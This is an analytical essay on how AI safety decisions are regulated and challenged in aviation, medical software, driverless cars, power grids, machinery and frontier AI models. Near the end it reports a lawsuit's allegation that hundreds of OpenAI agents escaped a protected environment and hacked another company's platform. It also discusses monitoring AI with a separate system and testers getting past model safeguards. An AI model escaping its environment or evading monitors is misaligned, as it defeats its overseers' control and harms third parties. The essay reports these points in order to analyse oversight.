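The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. EASA is more permissive in its guidance, accepting that developers may not always be able to open the black box and asking them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

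The proposal is general, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards these more specific requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for ED-324, the first dedicated industry standard for AI in aviation.

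EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) says it adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

Proposed Issue 03 still separates explanations for users from those for engineers, certifiers and investigators, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on its opening chapters. Issue 03 treats the operational design domain as a substitute for traceability, so engineers who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the declared limits. It also introduces "delegated oversight", in which a separate system monitors the AI in place of a person.

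An explanation written for a human is of little use to that separate system, which must detect errors that the AI misses. It cannot do this reliably if both fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

The essay describes another change, "net safety benefit". An AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This partly answers the objection that demanding too much proof can lead to deaths. But the manufacturer would need good evidence of the benefit, because otherwise the rule would let it rely on optimism instead of proof.

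### When a doctor can check the software

In the United States, an explanation can help keep medical software outside device regulation. Under a 2016 federal law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must support health professionals, not patients. The professional must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

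The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it interprets these conditions in revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. Suppose a program recommends a blood pressure drug, cites the guideline it followed, shows the kidney results that ruled out an alternative, and notes that a potassium test is missing. The doctor can check each of these, so the program can meet the fourth condition. If it gave only the drug's name, it would fail this condition and count as a device. The FDA also expects a plain-language account of the program's logic and of the data its developers used to build and validate it.

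The revised guidance is less strict than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This is sensible, because adding an option no doctor would choose does not make a recommendation easier to check.

The FDA accepts a doctor's review of the software's reasons in place of its own review only when the doctor has time to carry it out. It therefore treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device even if the software gives an excellent explanation.

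Under the law's condition about images, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays is likewise a device, whether or not it produces a heatmap. Its manufacturer must give the FDA evidence of its safety and performance, but no general rule requires an explanation of each result. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that encourage manufacturers to describe a model's logic where they can.

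The exemption's serious weakness is that it depends on whether a doctor could review the recommendation, not on whether she will or whether she would catch a mistake. Even doctors trained in AI have followed wrong recommendations about written cases. A developer can therefore avoid regulatory review by giving reasons that busy doctors rarely check. A trial with planted errors would be a better requirement, at least where a wrong recommendation could cause serious harm.

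### What a car must record

Vehicle rules contain much less about explaining a model and concentrate on safety cases and records. The UN regulation on driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its system is safe. Regulators also look at how the company manages safety and monitors its vehicles on the road. The manufacturer has to explain why it chose certain tests and limits, but not necessarily how a neural network recognises a cyclist.

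Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, which were written mainly for cars with human drivers.

The rules on recording are more specific. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers cars that can keep their lane and control their speed on motorways while a driver remains available. These cars must log when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. A separate event data recorder stores data such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash.

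Suppose such a car hits a man who has walked onto the road from a broken-down vehicle. The records show that the system was on and had not asked the driver to take over, so the system was driving. They also show that the car was travelling at 50 km/h when it began to brake, 0.4 seconds before the impact. The man was then less than 6 metres away, so the system braked far too late.

They do not explain why. The camera may have failed to detect the man, or the software may have misclassified him as a shadow or predicted that he would step back. Each fault would need a different repair. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what the system detected and predicted at each moment, and which software version it was running. EASA demands something close to this in EXP-09. A car company may keep such data for its own engineers, but unless a rule requires it, the company decides what to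 keep and for how long.

Germany requires more for driverless vehicles. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required records of data including position, speed, environmental conditions and outside commands in situations such as accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. Under an older provision for automated cars that still have a driver, the owner must arrange after an accident for the stored data to go to people who need it for a legal claim. This gives an injured person something like the loan applicant's access to her file, although the data contain much less information.

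### What a grid operator must receive

An electricity customer cannot use Article 86 of the AI Act to demand an explanation of software that protects the grid, but the company that runs the grid is entitled to information about it. Articles 12 to 14, which cover logs, information for deployers and human oversight, will apply to high-risk systems in infrastructure from 2 December 2027.

Suppose an electricity network company buys AI software that decides which districts to disconnect when supply suddenly falls. Article 12 requires the software to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and follow its operation. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for grid software. The provider therefore has some freedom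 to decide whether to record every input or only alarms and commands.

Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. This may be too short for a grid. If the software handles winter storms badly, an engineer investigating a January failure would want to compare it with the previous January, but those logs might be gone.

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. They must also describe its technical ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that it can sell an opaque model if it describes the model's performance and limits well enough. The network company would then know when to distrust the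 software, but not necessarily why the software had disconnected one district and not another.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. They must understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override or stop it. This works for a plan that engineers review the day before, but it works badly when grid frequency is collapsing and the software has a second or two to act, because an operator who had to approve each disconnection would be too late.

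The Act allows for this by making oversight depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For the grid, oversight could mean that engineers decide beforehand which circuits the software may never disconnect, rehearse for its failures, and can switch to a simpler protection scheme. A stop button alone would be dangerous because pressing it would leave the grid without protection. The Act therefore refers to bringing a system to a halt in a safe state.

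A company could easily satisfy these articles on paper. Mishchenko, Mowla and colleagues (2025) want to link each requirement to verification activities that organisations can carry out, document and compare. For Article 14, a simulator exercise would be much better evidence than a manual stating that operators can override the software. The company could include 20 wrong recommendations among 200 correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the operators rejected in time. If they rejected only five, the company should not rely on them as a safeguard.

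### Machinery under its own rules

Until 2026, the AI Act's requirements were also due to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery, such as a network that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed much of the Act, moved machinery into the group of products that already included aircraft and cars. For that group, the requirements take effect through each sector's own legislation, so Articles 12 to 14 will not apply directly to the robot arm's network.

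The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For safety systems whose behaviour can evolve, it requires data on safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept available for one year. Manufacturers must also provide for a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software, covering five years after each upload. The Commission can add requirements for AI to these rules.

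The machinery rules on records are arguably stronger than the AI Act's, since they require data to be kept for a year rather than six months and let an investigator see which version was running. But the data on safety decisions are kept to prove to the authorities that the machine complies with the law, and this provision gives a worker injured by the arm no right to see them. The Machinery Regulation also has no close equivalent to the AI Act's Article 14 requirement that supervisors remain aware of automation bias. Whether the move weakens protection will depend largely on what the Commission adds.

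### Interpretability in a safety case

Evidence about how a model works can play two roles in a safety case. In one, explainability is itself the property developers want to establish. Project Bluebird is a partnership between Britain's air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It has trained an AI agent to manage aircraft in a simulation of London's airspace that draws on more than 20 million flights. The goal of its assurance case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, is explainability.

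In other cases, an explanation is evidence for a claim about safety. *Explainable AI* (2026) compares this use to structural inspection. An engineer can test a bridge by driving heavy lorries over it, but also looks inside for cracks. Similarly, explanation methods may reveal whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental patterns in its data.

The manufacturer of the landing camera claims that its network will find runways at airports that were not in its training data. An assessor objects that the network may have memorised the surroundings of the training airports, much as some COVID-19 models relied on text markers at the edges of X-rays. The manufacturer replies that the network relies on the runway itself, and supports this with four pieces of evidence. The results in the table are invented.

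| Evidence | Result | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps for 2,000 pictures | The highlighted area lies mainly on the runway in 97% of them | The maps may not show what the network used |
| The same pictures with different surroundings | The estimated position stays within its limits every time | Edited pictures may differ from real ones |
| The same pictures with the runway erased | The network reports no runway every time | The network may still miss unusual runways |
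| Test flights at 20 new airports | The errors stay within their limits | Most of the flights took place in good weather |

The saliency maps are the weakest evidence. The edited pictures are stronger evidence because the engineers changed the feature in question and observed the result. The test flights do not depend on any explanation method, but they cannot show why the network succeeded. Together, the four results give the assessor a fairly good reason to drop the objection about surroundings.

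These tests do not show that the network is safe enough. No failures in 2,000 edited pictures means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. That limit is far higher than one in 10 million. The engineers also tested the surroundings only because someone had thought of them, so the tests might not reveal that a particular pattern of tyre marks confuses the network. The evidence also becomes doubtful when the manufacturer retrains the network, because the new version may rely on different features.

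For some systems, engineers can obtain a proof instead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Such a program can sometimes prove that no input within a defined region breaks a rule, which no finite number of tests can do. This is possible for ACAS Xu because engineers can state the rules mathematically in terms of a few numbers, such as distance and speed. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for which combinations of a million pixels show a runway.

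An assessor should therefore give more weight to a fault that an explanation method reveals, if direct tests confirm it, than to the method's failure to find one. If changing the surroundings moved the estimated runway position in even 20 of the 2,000 pictures, the manufacturer would have to retrain the network or restrict where pilots may use it. If the estimate never moved, the manufacturer would still need the test flights, the checks on inputs and confidence, and a pilot with enough time and height to abandon the landing.

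## Who can challenge a safety decision, and when?

How much people can find out about a safety decision, and achieve by challenging it, depends on who they are and when they act. The assessor who questions the landing camera can stop it from being used in flight until the manufacturer has a good answer. Passengers and people on the ground have weaker ways to object, most of them available only after something has gone wrong.

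| When | Who can challenge | What they can find out | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Independent assessors and certifying authorities | Whatever they can require the developer to show | Refusal, or approval with limits |
| Before use | The public, where the law invites comments | Mostly what the developer or authority publishes | A written answer, and sometimes a change |
| During use | Operators, and in some places police and emergency services | What they can see at the time | An override, a stop or a diversion |
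| After an accident | Official investigators | Recordings, wreckage and company records | Recommendations |
| After an incident | Regulators | Incident reports and answers to their questions | A recall, or a restricted or suspended permit |
| After an injury | The injured person or the family | What a court orders the company to disclose | Compensation |

### Before use

In California, two agencies must approve a driverless taxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service.

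California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, revised in 2026, requires most manufacturers to test for at least 50,000 miles in the conditions where they want to operate. That is far too little driving to prove statistically that the cars are safe, so the written safety case matters much more. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case but does not have to. Manufacturers need only describe how their evidence supports the case because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the evidence itself may be "highly technical and voluminous". A reviewer can spot a missing argument in such a description but would have trouble spotting a badly run test. The DMV can demand more information, but its staff need to know what to ask for.

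Anyone could comment on the rules themselves in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026. Some of the resulting changes suited manufacturers. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies with driverless lorries list all their routes. It also stopped requiring a report every time a test driver switched off the automation, and now requires one only for takeovers that follow a system failure. The DMV says the old reports gave little insight into safety, but outsiders now have less to examine.

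The public can also object to a particular company's plans. In November 2025 the DMV allowed the driverless taxi company Waymo to operate in more of the state, and in January 2026 Waymo asked the Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), anyone may protest against such a request within 20 days, and San Diego's public transport authority and taxi advisory committee both did. The transport authority feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, and pointed to a power cut in San Francisco the previous month. Both bodies also objected to the effect on taxis. Waymo received 29 responses in support, including several from organisations for blind people.

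The Commission's staff rejected both protests in August 2026 without deciding whether the cars were likely to block the tracks. A protest can succeed only on certain grounds, such as a material error in the company's data, and it cannot reopen settled policy. The staff said that road safety was a matter for the DMV, but the DMV had approved the expansion more than two months before the protest period opened. The transport authority therefore had a right to object only to an agency that would not judge its safety concern. An agency that decides whether cars are safe on the road should hear objections about their safety before it decides.

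### During use

Once a system is running, the quickest way to challenge its decision is for an operator to override it, which works only if the operator recognises the error in time. A system can also stop itself, for example by pulling over, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain). Whether this is safe depends on where it stops, since a driverless car that halts on a trolley track may protect its passenger but endanger everyone on the trolley.

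In California, emergency officials can require a company to direct its driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also issue a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must send to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice comes too late to prevent that violation, but a series of notices could reveal a fault. Waymo's passengers can ask for urgent help through a screen in the car, but pedestrians have nothing comparable.

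### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators could reconstruct the system's mistakes because the car had recorded them. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

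The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to make a crash less severe, so it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

By a rough calculation, braking immediately could have slowed the car to about 15 miles an hour before it hit her. At 42 miles an hour, about the car's speed at the time, a car covers roughly 22 metres in 1.2 seconds. The estimate assumes that the car brakes over that distance, losing 7 metres per second of speed every second. Real brakes take a moment to respond, so this is the best case, but pedestrians are much more likely to survive a slower impact.

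Herzberg could not have challenged this design, because she had no way of knowing about it. An official could have questioned it before the tests began, but the NTSB found that Arizona had no application process focused on safety. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking what the remaining one was doing. The operator had completed the same route 73 times without a crash, and her inattention was a predictable result of doing a monotonous job alone with almost no supervision. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk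 while impaired by drugs.

### Why accident investigators do not assign blame

The NTSB describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and its job is to prevent future accidents. People may speak more openly when their answers will not decide who pays or goes to prison. The approach also encourages investigators to keep looking after they have found somebody at fault. A court trying the operator could have considered only her phone use, but the NTSB also asked why Uber had left her alone with the phone.

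Investigators need companies' help to understand their technology, so the official parties to the Tempe investigation were Volvo, Uber's self-driving unit and Arizona's transport department. Herzberg's relatives were not parties, and NTSB rules bar lawyers for victims or insurers from that role. It is awkward that the company whose car killed her could contribute to the technical work while her family could not. Letting relatives submit questions that the investigators must answer would be fairer, and it need not turn the investigation into a lawsuit.

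Families still get an expert account of the death, with supporting documents, that few could afford to commission. But an investigation gives them no compensation, and federal law forbids anyone to use the NTSB's report as evidence in a damages claim. The ban does not cover the investigators' separate factual reports, so a lawyer can read the NTSB's conclusions to learn where to look and then rely on those reports and the company's own records.

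The NTSB can only make recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing driverless cars, and to evaluate the assessments. NHTSA replied in March 2020 but left the assessments voluntary. Uber responded faster, putting a second operator back in its cars and restoring Volvo's braking system. According to Fortune (2019), it also told the NTSB that its new software would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

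Other proceedings dealt with compensation and criminal charges. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The settlement may have helped the family, but the public learned nothing from it about why the car had failed to brake.

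### Waymo's cars on the freeways

Regulators can act before anyone dies. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that it did so because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Three had driven into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, which the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates to 5 November. Another seemed to try to get past a Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo had already faced restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May.

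The order applies to paid rides and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). California cannot regulate freeways in other states, but Waymo paused its freeway service across the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

The DMV normally has to give a manufacturer 30 days' notice before restricting its permit, but it can act immediately if the cars pose "an imminent hazard". The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force until then. A welfare recipient in the United States is entitled to a hearing before the state stops her payments, but Waymo gets one only after the restriction takes effect. This difference is justified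 because a road worker could be killed while the DMV waited for a hearing, whereas a mistaken restriction costs Waymo a few weeks of freeway revenue. Waymo would have more reason to complain that the DMV's director or a member of its staff will hear the case.

Road workers have the most at stake, but the rules let only the manufacturer request a hearing. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The rules do not give the workers or their union a say at this stage, although they know how crews set out cones and signs and how often the layout changes overnight. They have good reason to want a say, since the corrections made after May did not prevent the incidents in November.

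*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems. It advises challengers to treat carrying out a promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. Waymo's second restriction illustrates this advice well. Because the study used well-documented cases, it can't show how often challenges succeed.

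The repeated incidents were enough for the DMV to stop the cars, and it did not have to find out first why they drove into the construction zones. Waymo will need to understand the cause to show that its repair works. This division of the burden is sensible because the company has the software and the recordings and wants permission to continue.

### How an injured person can obtain evidence in Europe

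Unlike the DMV, a man hit by a driverless car can make the company answer his questions only by going to court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is meant to make getting answers easier. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not for a refused loan. They don't need to have bought the product, so a pedestrian can claim as well as a passenger.

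The injured man must still prove that the car was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. But under Article 9, he can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence once he has shown that his claim is plausible. If he has medical records, a witness and data showing that the car began to brake only 0.4 seconds before it hit him, the court could order the company to hand over its records of what the software detected. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, because raw sensor readings would be of little use to him.

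Article 10 helps him in several situations by letting the court presume part of what he would otherwise have to prove.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm | The product was defective |
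| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. Suppose the company discloses everything, but no expert can say why the neural network failed to recognise the man. Under the old rules, this uncertainty could defeat his claim. Now he can succeed by showing that the car was probably defective, perhaps because it failed to detect a clearly visible pedestrian whom other cars detected in tests. He does not have to explain how the network works or why that makes his case hard to prove.

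The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that he stepped out too late for any car to stop. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Companies will probably use this defence for unexpected behaviour by neural networks, and courts will have to decide whether a company must prove more than that its own tests did not reveal the defect.

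The directive gives companies a strong reason to keep good records, because missing evidence may count against them. But the man has to be injured before he can use it, and compensation does not require the company to repair the other cars. Requiring those repairs remains the regulator's job. If the regulator orders a recall, the court must take this into account when it decides whether the car was defective, which can also help victims.

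### When developers judge their own models

Unlike cars and aircraft, general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, mostly have no regulator that decides whether they may operate. Their developers run most of the safety tests, decide what results are good enough and release the models. Some developers now present their reasoning as a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues argue that these safety cases leave out much of what makes the method valuable in engineering. Developers tend to write them after training a model, to justify releasing it, so the argument is essentially that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage of design, and a bird-strike test is only part of the evidence. A comparable case for an AI model would also have to cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove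 information about biological weapons from the training data.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that supports a claim about cyberattacks directly with test results, without an argument to connect them. Suppose a model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test. This supports the claim that it cannot help attackers only if the tasks were realistic, the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance, and attackers will not have better tools. An outsider can challenge each of these assumptions once the developer has written it down, but without the argument can only accept or reject the score. Feakins and colleagues warn that without such arguments, safety cases can become "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision already made.

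Some of the difficulty comes from the technology. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and often have no agreed correct answers to test it against. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, that model may also change without notice, so that the safety case describes a version no longer in use. Lee and colleagues propose that regulators or accredited outsiders check each safety case and that a registry keep the approved versions. The registry would give a challenger a fixed document to criticise, if people outside government could see at least part of it.

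The law gives the public few ways to challenge a safety decision. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Companies that build products on a model have an explicit right to complain to the Commission's AI Office, and an official panel of scientists can send the office alerts. Ordinary users have no equivalent right to a decision about a model's safety. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models lets members of the public report serious incidents to the state, but only the attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

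On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or releasing more capable systems and from letting AI conduct research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

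The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Someone who fears that a future model will help terrorists has not yet had such a loss. An organisation may be able to sue, because the California Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that staff time spent countering a practice that threatens an organisation's mission can count as a loss. A campaign group's staff costs may therefore count for more in court than a person's fear for her life, but without the loss requirement anyone could sue over any risk.

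Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies largely on statements by the companies and their leaders. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. It also alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice.

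These are good reasons to want outside scrutiny, but they are weaker grounds for a complete halt. A judge cannot tell from a chief executive's forecast which model would be too dangerous, and an escape by existing agents does not mean that every more capable system will be uncontrollable. The court would also have to define "more capable" and monitor compliance, which a specialised regulator could do much better. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that no regulator has taken on that job. If the case gets far enough for them to demand internal documents, those may be more useful to the public than the order they are asking for.

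People cannot rely on compensation for the worst risks. The complaint quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. California requires a driverless car company to show that it can pay damages before it puts its cars on the road. If nobody could pay for the harm a model might do, a right to sue afterwards is of little use, so the challenge has to come before release.

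### What would wider public challenge cost?

Companies worry most about delay. The Commission took 198 days to approve Waymo's updated passenger plan, but the two protest periods took up only 30 of those days, and staff could work on the request in the meantime. Allowing comments therefore adds little delay. A right to stop a launch until a court has ruled would add far more, and competitors would have a strong incentive to use it. San Diego's taxi committee openly objected to losing business. Regulators should still hear such objectors, because a taxi driver may know where a stalled car would block an ambulance, but they should consider only the safety evidence.

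A reasonable compromise would be to let anyone submit a specific safety objection before approval and require the regulator to answer it in writing. The San Diego transport authority would then have learned whether the DMV had considered the trolley tracks, and a court could have checked whether the answer made sense. Neither the objector nor the court would need the power to redesign the car.

Confidentiality justifies restricting who sees the full safety case, but not hiding it from everyone outside the company and the regulator. An independent expert can read the test results under a duty of secrecy, much as courts examine trade secrets in disputes over credit scores. The company can publish the main claims, the assumptions behind them and the expert's remaining doubts. The maker of a driverless car, for example, might publish how often the car misreads temporary road signs, but not the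 code that reads them.

Security is a more serious obstacle for general-purpose models and power grids. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons would also show other people how to do it, so developers should keep those details secret. They can still disclose that the testers succeeded, how much effort it took, who checked the fix and whether that person was free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.
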